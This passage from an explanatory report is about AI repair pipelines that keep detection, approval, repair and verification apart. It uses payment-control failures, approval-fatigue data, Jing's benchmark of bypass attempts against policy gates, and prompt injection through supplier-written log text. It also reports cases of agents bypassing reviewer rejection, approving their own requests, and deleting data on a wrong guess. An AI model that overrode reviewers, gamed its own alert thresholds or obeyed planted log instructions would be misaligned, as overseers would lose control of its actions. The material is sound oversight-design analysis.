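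That hour would still be wasted if the approver had nothing useful to add, so the agent could reasonably restore the setting immediately. It could also hold new payments over $10,000 until someone has looked at them, though some suppliers would then be paid late. The reversals and the 37 clearances most need a proper review, and the company has time for one because the harm from those 40 payments has already happened and will not grow much in a day.

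Averages can be misleading here. If a thief had switched off the second approval to send one very large payment, the first hour might matter more than the next six days. Companies should therefore base the permitted delay on the largest loss the fault allows as well as the usual rate of loss.

### Approving without reviewing

Even when there is time for a second approval, an approver who gets too many requests may stop paying attention. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says these requests lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop looking closely at what they approve. An Amazon engineer, speaking anonymously, told Nolan that some colleagues had become so reliant on AI that they no longer reviewed its code.

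By August 2026, users were approving 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of the requests were probably for safe, routine commands, and an attentive user would approve nearly all of those, so this figure alone does not prove that users were careless.

Hyrax, a software blog, describes a more informative test by Anthropic that used commands known to be dangerous. People blocked only 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier, which approves or blocks commands in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and its performance did not decline during a session.

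Adding a human this tired to the classifier would help little. If their errors were unrelated, the share of dangerous commands missed would fall from 11% with the classifier alone to about 9.5% with both (0.11 × 0.864). The human would have to read every request, and might read even less carefully knowing that the classifier was there.

Anthropic used these results to justify making the classifier the default for most of its individual and team plans, so it had a commercial interest in them. Users who leave their agents alone also get more done, and probably use the product more. The company reports that auto mode users on its team and enterprise plans submit about 25% more code changes for review. Some of that difference may be because productive users were more likely to adopt the new mode, but it is still the best indication in these figures of how much constant approval slows ordinary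 work.

The classifier's advantage may not carry over to payments. A command that deletes a database often looks dangerous by itself, but recognizing the danger in the $14,800 payment requires seeing the previous month's invoice. A company would also need to know how many legitimate repairs the classifier blocks.

Hyrax reports that the same users rejected 39% of the agent's whole plans, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Some surely rejected a plan because they wanted a different design, not because it was unsafe. But the gap suggests that people do read what they approve when the decision is large enough and does not come up too often.

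A company could therefore replace separate requests for the 40 payments with fewer and better decisions. Suppose a manager who approves the 37 cleared payments one by one has a 13.6% chance of catching the duplicate, the same chance that people in Anthropic's test had of catching a dangerous command. A manager who instead examines ten of these payments at random has a 27% chance of opening the right file. Sampling is better if the manager then recognises the duplicate more than about half the time, which is plausible if the file includes the supplier's recent payments.

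## Pipelines that separate detection, approval, repair and verification

Several teams have built repair systems that divide the work among programs with different permissions, and at least one runs on live equipment. In tests, such systems have repaired faults at least as well as a single agent using the same model. Much of their protection comes from fixed software limits on what each program can do, rather than from AI agents checking one another.

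### The forty payments in eight stages

A separated pipeline for the 40 payments could have the eight stages below. The conflict matrix requires only four actors, so some stages can share one.

| Stage | Input | Output | Permissions | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | Payments, settings, change logs | An alert listing 40 payments | Read only | Misses payments outside its rule |
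| Structured finding | The alert | A form with fixed fields | Create findings | Loses a detail that has no field |
| Judge | The finding, invoices, supplier history | A verdict on each payment | Read only | Clears the duplicate |
| Proposed repair | The verdicts | A list of exact changes | Create proposals | Proposes too much or too little |
| Policy gate | The proposals | Allow, refuse or escalate | Issue approvals | Has no rule for an unforeseen case |
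| Executor | A proposal and its approval | The change and a receipt | Make approved changes | Stops halfway or repeats a change |
| Verifier | The original check, the live systems | Pass or fail | Read, run test payments | Uses a check narrower than the fault |
| Record | An entry from every stage | A permanent history | Add entries, never edit them | Loses entries |

The detector compares payments with the approval rule, which only a manager can edit, and finds 40 that were sent with only one approval. Ordinary software then turns the detector's alert into a finding with fixed fields for the control, the changed setting, the dates and the payment numbers.

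The judge reads the invoices and each supplier's recent payments, and marks every payment "clear" or "reverse". The company should treat "let payment 23 stand" as a proposal too, even though clearing a payment changes no system. The policy gate then receives 41 proposals, including the one for the restored setting.

Proposals are easier to check if the model cannot write them freely. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) describes a design for security monitoring in which the model picks from a fixed list of actions, and ordinary software builds the command and validates each part. With the same design, a payments model could choose "reverse payment" and supply a number, but could not invent another kind of transaction. *AIR* (2026) found that repairs succeeded much less often when the agent devised them itself than when it followed a structured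 procedure.

The gate applies fixed rules. It could allow any change that restores a setting to the value managers last approved, and send every reversal to a manager. For clearances, one rule could escalate any payment with the same supplier and amount as an earlier one. That rule would flag the $14,800 duplicate without any AI, but it would also flag the monthly rent, so somebody has to look at the matches.

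The executor needs a separate approval for each exact change. When the gate approves "reverse payment 12, $11,300", it stores a hash of that text, a short code that will almost certainly differ if anyone alters the text. The executor recomputes the hash before acting and stops if the two differ. It also marks the approval as used, so retrying after a slow response from the payment system requires a new approval. This prevents the executor from accidentally reversing the same payment twice.

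The verifier reruns the version of the check that raised the alert. If somebody has since raised the alert threshold to $25,000, the new version could pass a control that the original would fail. *COHORT* (2026) uses the same check before and after repairs on simulated networks, where a judge agent replays an attack and compares how many steps succeed. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends auditing the logs for unauthorised changes to the rules that define success.

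Rerunning the original check on the same six days would still flag the 37 cleared payments, because each still has only one approval. The check will pass only when someone with the authority adds the missing approvals. Exempting cleared payments from the check would suppress correct flags. The check also cannot detect that one of the payments is a duplicate, so the verifier needs the suppliers' statements too.

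Each stage adds its own entries to the record. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that split fault diagnosis into four logged stages, so engineers could find the stage that failed and rerun the work from there. If the company discovers the duplicate months later, it could similarly trace the mistake to the judge or to a missing rule at the gate. Full logs become expensive, so the paper recommends storing identifiers and hashes that point to the documents.

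### Why the log reader should not hold repair rights

Outsiders write part of what appears in a company's logs. A supplier, for example, chooses the wording of an invoice and the payment reference, and the company's systems copy both unchanged. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) therefore recommends assuming that an adversary can place text in the logs, and separating fields supplied by outsiders from those generated by the system. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) extends the warning to support tickets, written repair procedures and chat transcripts, which may also be out of date.

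Neelou, Novikov and colleagues (2025) explain in *A2AS* that a language model receives its instructions and its data in the same stream of text, without a clear boundary between them. Someone who can get text into a log may therefore be able to influence the agent that reads it. The harm depends on the agent's permissions. A misled detector with read-only access can raise a false alert or miss a real failure, while a misled agent with repair rights can change the live system. According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, researchers have used misleading log data to steer operations agents into compromising the systems they managed.

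Filters reduce this risk. The researchers blocked those attacks by cleaning the log data before the agents read it, without hurting normal performance. The filter in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* raised detection of planted instructions from 25.0% to 94.5%, while wrongly flagging 0.1% of harmless text. But it still missed about one in 18, and its developers had built the test set themselves.

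Separation limits the damage from the rest but cannot prevent all of it. The judge has to read invoices, and a misleading invoice could still lead it to clear a payment. That is a good reason to have the gate compare payments by supplier and amount, which persuasive wording does not affect.

### Jing's four-role design

Jing's September 2026 paper reports the most detailed test of separated duties for AI agents. It divides the work among four roles. A planner drafts each action, and a policy gate with 17 fixed rules allows it, refuses it or asks for human approval. An executor carries out the actions that pass, and an auditor later reviews the record. Jing assumed that the agent was hostile or controlled by an attacker, but could not alter the gate, the rules or the record.

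The benchmark has 313 cases: 54 normal tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 attempts to bypass the rules, 31 attempts to misuse an approval and 32 deliberate breakdowns, such as a missing rule file. The main result covers the 117 bypass attempts that could run.

| Design | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Direct execution | 98.3% |
| Simple gate that looks for forbidden text | 43.6% |
| Full four-role design | 30.8% |
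| Full design with an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% |

A sandbox confines a program to certain files and actions, regardless of who approved them. It stopped 27 of the 36 attempts that had got past the full design. Sandboxing is not separation of duties, and a company could also sandbox a single agent. None of Jing's eight variants was a sandboxed single agent, so it is unclear how much the four roles add once a sandbox is in place.

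The 7.7% comes from a software model of the sandbox. Jing also reran 94 of the commands on the real sandbox, and five of the 66 that gave a usable result took effect (7.6%). The two rates are close, but none of these five commands was among the five that the model had predicted. The deployed design also had a "false allow" rate of 23.0%, which fits 17 of the 74 openly dangerous operations. Jing counted every request for human approval as granted, assuming that the agent might approve itself. A careful human approver would presumably have refused some of these requests.

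The deployed design refused six of the 54 normal tasks (11.1%). The gate had allowed all six, but the sandbox permitted changes in fewer places than the gate. Aligning the two lists of permitted locations should prevent many of these refusals. In a payments pipeline, the same mismatch would let a manager approve a reversal that the payment system then rejects.

Jing's tests also show why an approval should cover one exact change. An early version tied each approval to a description of the action, and in two of seven trials a file altered after approval deleted a decoy. When Jing tied the approval to the file's exact contents, no altered file ran in any of the seven trials. Across the benchmark, the system blocked 90.3% of such alterations with this check, compared with 61.3% without it. Making approvals single-use increased the proportion of reuse attempts blocked from 77.8% to 100%.

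The record was complete when one program wrote to it, but two programs writing at once lost 9.66% of the entries, and eight lost 31.32%. A lock that made the programs take turns eliminated the losses, although each write took about 4.5 times as long. This matters for any pipeline in which several stages write to the same record. *SAFEFLOW* (2025) marks each logged action as incomplete or complete, so that an interrupted repair is visible afterwards.

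Written instructions alone worked poorly. Jing told Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra to get explicit approval before any dangerous action, then asked each to rule on 150 cases five times. Together they permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations and 94.7% of the attempts to get around the rules. These figures again count a request for approval as permission, so they apply to an agent that can approve its own requests. GPT-6 Astra asked for approval in about a third of its rulings, and some of those requests would have worked as a safeguard if there had been a separate approver.

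Jing worked alone, designed both the system and the benchmark, and ran everything on one Windows computer, with the longest runs lasting about a day. The study excluded collusion between agents, so it cannot show whether the design would withstand a coordinator that directs the planner and influences the approver.

### SHIELDS and the expiring veto

*SHIELDS* (Hamara, Horne and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that separates detection, approval, repair and verification. The system brings Linux computers into line with the US Defense Department's security settings, a task close to repairing controls. A standard scanner finds the settings that fail. A triage agent decides which are safe to repair, a remedy agent proposes and makes the changes, and two more agents review them. The scanner then checks the same settings again. The system logs failed partition and file-system settings as unresolved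 and never tries to repair them, because a mistake could make the computer unusable.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had the best result, repairing 110 of 150 findings (73.3%) on the largest of three test machines. Other models repaired between 24.7% and 72.0% of the findings on that machine. On the smallest machine, gpt-oss-120b repaired only four of 13. Hamara and colleagues say that the largest machine began with about 250 findings, but their results cover 150. Measured against all 250, the best repair rate would be 44%.

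The rescan is the soundest part of the design because the scanner applies fixed rules and does not depend on the remedy agent's assessment. But the rescan checks only whether the setting now complies. The paper does not count how many repairs broke something else, and it leaves a formal rollback system to future work.

The reviewers cannot always block a change. According to the main text, both must approve before the remedy agent makes a change. But in the prompt reprinted in the paper, the agent is instructed to "proceed with your best plan" if the reviewer rejects three attempts. Hamara and colleagues do not report how often this happened. A conflict matrix would show approval and repair assigned to different agents, even though the remedy agent can proceed without approval. A policy gate that issues credentials for each change would prevent this, because a rejected plan would receive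 none.

### Repairing faults in cloud systems

In *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, Malik (2026), who works on Microsoft's Azure network, describes a system in production at a major cloud provider. One agent classifies each network fault, a second plans the repair, a third carries it out and a fourth verifies it. The system resolves more than 90% of well-understood faults without human help, in minutes instead of hours. Fewer than 5% of repairs were unnecessary, and Malik reports that none of these affected customers.

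The amount of human approval depends on the type of fault:

| Level | What the system may do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Suggest a repair for a person to make |
| 1 | Make a repair after a person approves it |
| 2 | Make a repair, which a person reviews afterwards |
| 3 | Repair approved types of fault without a person |
| 4 | Also refine its own procedures |

A type of fault moves up a level only after a sustained good record, and moves down automatically if failures rise. Every action must be reversible, and the system blocks any repair that could affect too many devices or customers. Level 4, where the repairer rewrites its own procedures, is the most doubtful because the repairer comes close to setting the rules by which others judge it.

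Malik does not say how many incidents there were, so readers cannot tell how much experience supports the claim that no customers were harmed. The verifier is also less independent than its separate role implies. It checks the device against the outcome the planning agent specified, which may be wrong if that agent misdiagnosed the fault. The verifier also checks the device's general health and looks for later deterioration, which could still catch some of these mistakes.

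Undoing failed repairs can matter as much as reviewing them beforehand. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a cloud repair system whose detection and diagnosis agents can only read. A third agent makes repairs, and a fourth component can undo them. The system measures the severity of a fault by a weighted sum:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service commitments + w₃ × lost capacity

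The system keeps a repair if severity afterwards is no higher than before, and otherwise restores the earlier state. In one example, severity rises from 12 to 18 during a repair and then falls to 9, so the system keeps the repair. In another, severity rises from 15 to 30, so the system restores the state in which severity was 15.

With GPT-4o, STRATUS solved nine of 13 repair problems when it could undo a failed attempt before retrying. It solved three when it could retry without undoing the failed attempt, and two when it had only one attempt. The full version took about 13 minutes per problem on average, compared with just over one minute for a single attempt. In eight problems from a second benchmark, STRATUS succeeded by restarting failed components, because the artificial faults did not survive a restart. Chen, Pan and colleagues acknowledge that restarting may not fix real faults that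 persist.

The severity score would be a poor safeguard for an agent that can edit its own alerts. Raising the payment threshold to $25,000 would reduce the number of alerts, so the system would keep the change. STRATUS can restore a setting, but it can't undo effects outside the computer, such as a supplier knowing that the company took back a payment.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AOI* that separation can even improve performance. AOI's coordinator cannot access the system directly. One agent explores with read-only commands, and another makes changes from an approved list. The researchers compared AOI with STRATUS and with an ordinary single agent on 86 cloud tasks, 13 of which required a repair.

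| Model and design | All tasks solved | Repair tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, single agent | 14.7% | 7.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, STRATUS | 43.0% | 23.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, AOI | 58.1% | 53.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, single agent | 57.0% | 76.9% |

Yang and colleagues attribute the result to separating reading from writing, which makes the system gather evidence before it changes anything. However, AOI also summarises and stores evidence differently, and STRATUS already separated reading from writing, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of that separation. The stronger model working alone also made more successful repairs than the weaker model in the divided system. The results are still evidence that separation need not reduce an agent's ability.

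Separating these stages might plausibly help. In *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity*, Lazer, Aryal and colleagues (2026) report the argument that each stage of cyber defence should have its own agent because an agent with fewer possible actions is easier to train.

### The thermostat objection

Engineers have long combined detection and correction in one device, as in a thermostat. Error-correcting memory detects and corrects flipped bits without approval from a second chip. Cloud platforms such as Kubernetes continually compare the system's actual state with the intended state and correct the difference. By this reasoning, an agent that restores a disabled approval setting is another control loop, and a second approver would only slow it down.

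This is a good argument for restoring the setting automatically, because the correct value is known in advance, the action is always the same, and the loop cannot change its own target. It is a weaker argument for letting the agent judge 40 payments, because there is no known correct value to restore. An agent that can edit its alert threshold also differs from a thermostat, because the occupants choose the thermostat's target temperature.

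Even simple control loops often have a separate safeguard. A boiler has a thermostat to control the water temperature and an independent cutout that shuts off the burner if the water gets dangerously hot. If the thermostat's sensor sticks at a low reading, the thermostat keeps the burner on, however hot the water gets. The cutout has its own sensor, so the same fault does not affect it. The cutout does not check the thermostat's ordinary operation or diagnose the fault.

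Nuclear regulators apply the same idea. The US design criteria for nuclear power plants, which CustomsMobile reprints, include one titled "Separation of Protection and Control Systems". The control system keeps the reactor running normally, and the protection system shuts it down if conditions become unsafe. The two systems may share parts, but if a shared part fails, adequate protection must remain.

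How much separation is required depends on the hazard. In its guidance, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepts that most of the smaller facilities covered, such as research reactors, can keep risk low enough without separating their protection systems from other systems. This is a useful precedent for requiring less separation where an agent's repairs could do little harm.

For payments, the equivalent of the boiler's cutout could be a limit at the company's bank. The bank might refuse to send more than $200,000 in a day unless two named people release the money, whatever the company's own system has approved. The agent would have no access to this limit, which would still work if the agent's repair failed or an attacker took over the agent.

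*RIL-1101*, an NRC document on digital safety systems, warns that connections between software components can undermine apparently separate safeguards and are harder to see than wires and pipes. For example, the bank's limit would give little protection if the agent could read a file containing both people's login details.

A protection layer also cannot correct ordinary misjudgements such as the $14,800 duplicate, which is far below any sensible emergency limit. The industrial precedent supports fast automatic repair with an independent limit, but the company still needs someone to check the agent's decisions about individual payments.

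### When one agent could do both

The following proposal is based on this evidence, but nobody has tested it as a whole. One agent could both detect and repair a failure if someone else can completely undo the repair, a fixed limit caps the harm it can do, and an independent check can easily confirm that it worked. People should decide in advance which repairs qualify, because an agent that classifies its own repairs is in effect approving them.

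| Action | Can someone undo it? | Is the harm capped? | Is it cheap to verify? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the second approval | Yes | Yes | Yes | The agent |
| Hold new payments over $10,000 for up to four hours | Yes | Yes, some suppliers are paid late | Yes | The agent |
| Reverse a payment | Only partly | Yes, at the amount paid | No | A manager |
| Clear a payment | Only if the supplier refunds it | Yes, at the amount paid | No | A manager, after a check against supplier statements |
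| Change a detection rule | Yes | No, later failures may stay hidden | No | A manager |

Existing designs contain parts of this scheme. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a security system, may take only reversible measures on its own, such as isolating an email. Irreversible ones need human authorisation, and the system must attach a script for undoing every action it proposes. *Diviner* (2026) examined several thousand incidents in recommendation and ranking systems. Incidents that engineers resolved by reverting a change or redirecting traffic are much better suited to automatic repair than those that required repairing data and validating several services.

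Outside software, the hardest condition to meet may be that results are easy to verify. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) observes that agents do well at software engineering because programs can check the results and errors appear quickly. They struggle more in fields such as law, where a qualified person has to assess the work. A program can check whether an approval setting has been restored, but checking a decision about whether an invoice is legitimate often requires a qualified person.

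Even permitted repairs need compensating controls. The simplest is a cap on the number of repairs, because a limit on the size of each one would not prevent hundreds of small mistakes. If the company let the agent reverse payments of up to $500 by itself, with no more than ten reversals a day and a daily review, wrong reversals could total at most $5,000 before somebody reviewed them.

The company could also plant payments with known answers among the real ones. If the agent misses 10% of duplicates, planting 20 duplicates gives an 88% chance of exposing at least one miss (1 − 0.9²⁰). Sampling also becomes more informative over time. If one of 37 clearances is wrong, a reviewer who checks ten has a 27% chance of finding the error. Over five such incidents, the chance of finding at least one error rises to 79%. As in Malik's system, a poor result should automatically reduce what the agent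 may do alone.

People also need a way to take over if the agent or the gate stops working. *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) recommends keeping the traditional human interfaces available as a fallback. In the payments system, this would let a manager restore the approval setting by hand.

### The case against the proposal

The exception for fast repairs may be unnecessary. A gate with fixed rules can approve the restored setting almost instantly, and Jing's gate used no AI, so it incurred no model fees. It would be better for the company to keep the gate and add a rule that always allows this one change than to let the agent bypass it. The agent would still choose when to make the repair, but it could not expand its permission to cover other changes.

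People and agents may also misjudge which actions are reversible or harmless. The agent at PocketOS guessed that its deletion would affect only a test system, and the founder did not know what the access token allowed. Jing assumed that a sandbox that blocked writing outside a certain area would also block deletion there, but tests showed that it did not. Trying repairs in a simulated copy first can help. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) proposes such a check but cautions that a good simulator score does not guarantee what a repair will do in the live system.

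A run of successful repairs is weaker evidence of an agent's reliability than it seems. If an agent makes 30 repairs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be nearly 10%, at the 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate of 1% or more takes about 300 such repairs. A company whose payment control breaks twice a year will never collect that many, but its managers may expand the agent's permissions anyway because nothing has gone wrong yet.

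Neelou and colleagues argue that designs that isolate models from one another are too complex for many companies. They have an interest in this conclusion, because the framework they propose relies partly on security instructions inside the prompt. Jing's results suggest that depending on instructions alone is risky. But complexity can cause problems too. Jing's system had four defects that no design review had found, including one that disabled some functions and made the system look safer because it refused more.

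A small company could use a much shorter pipeline. Its agent would read the records and propose repairs, a fixed rule would restore the approval setting, and the owner would approve everything else after looking at the supplier's statement.
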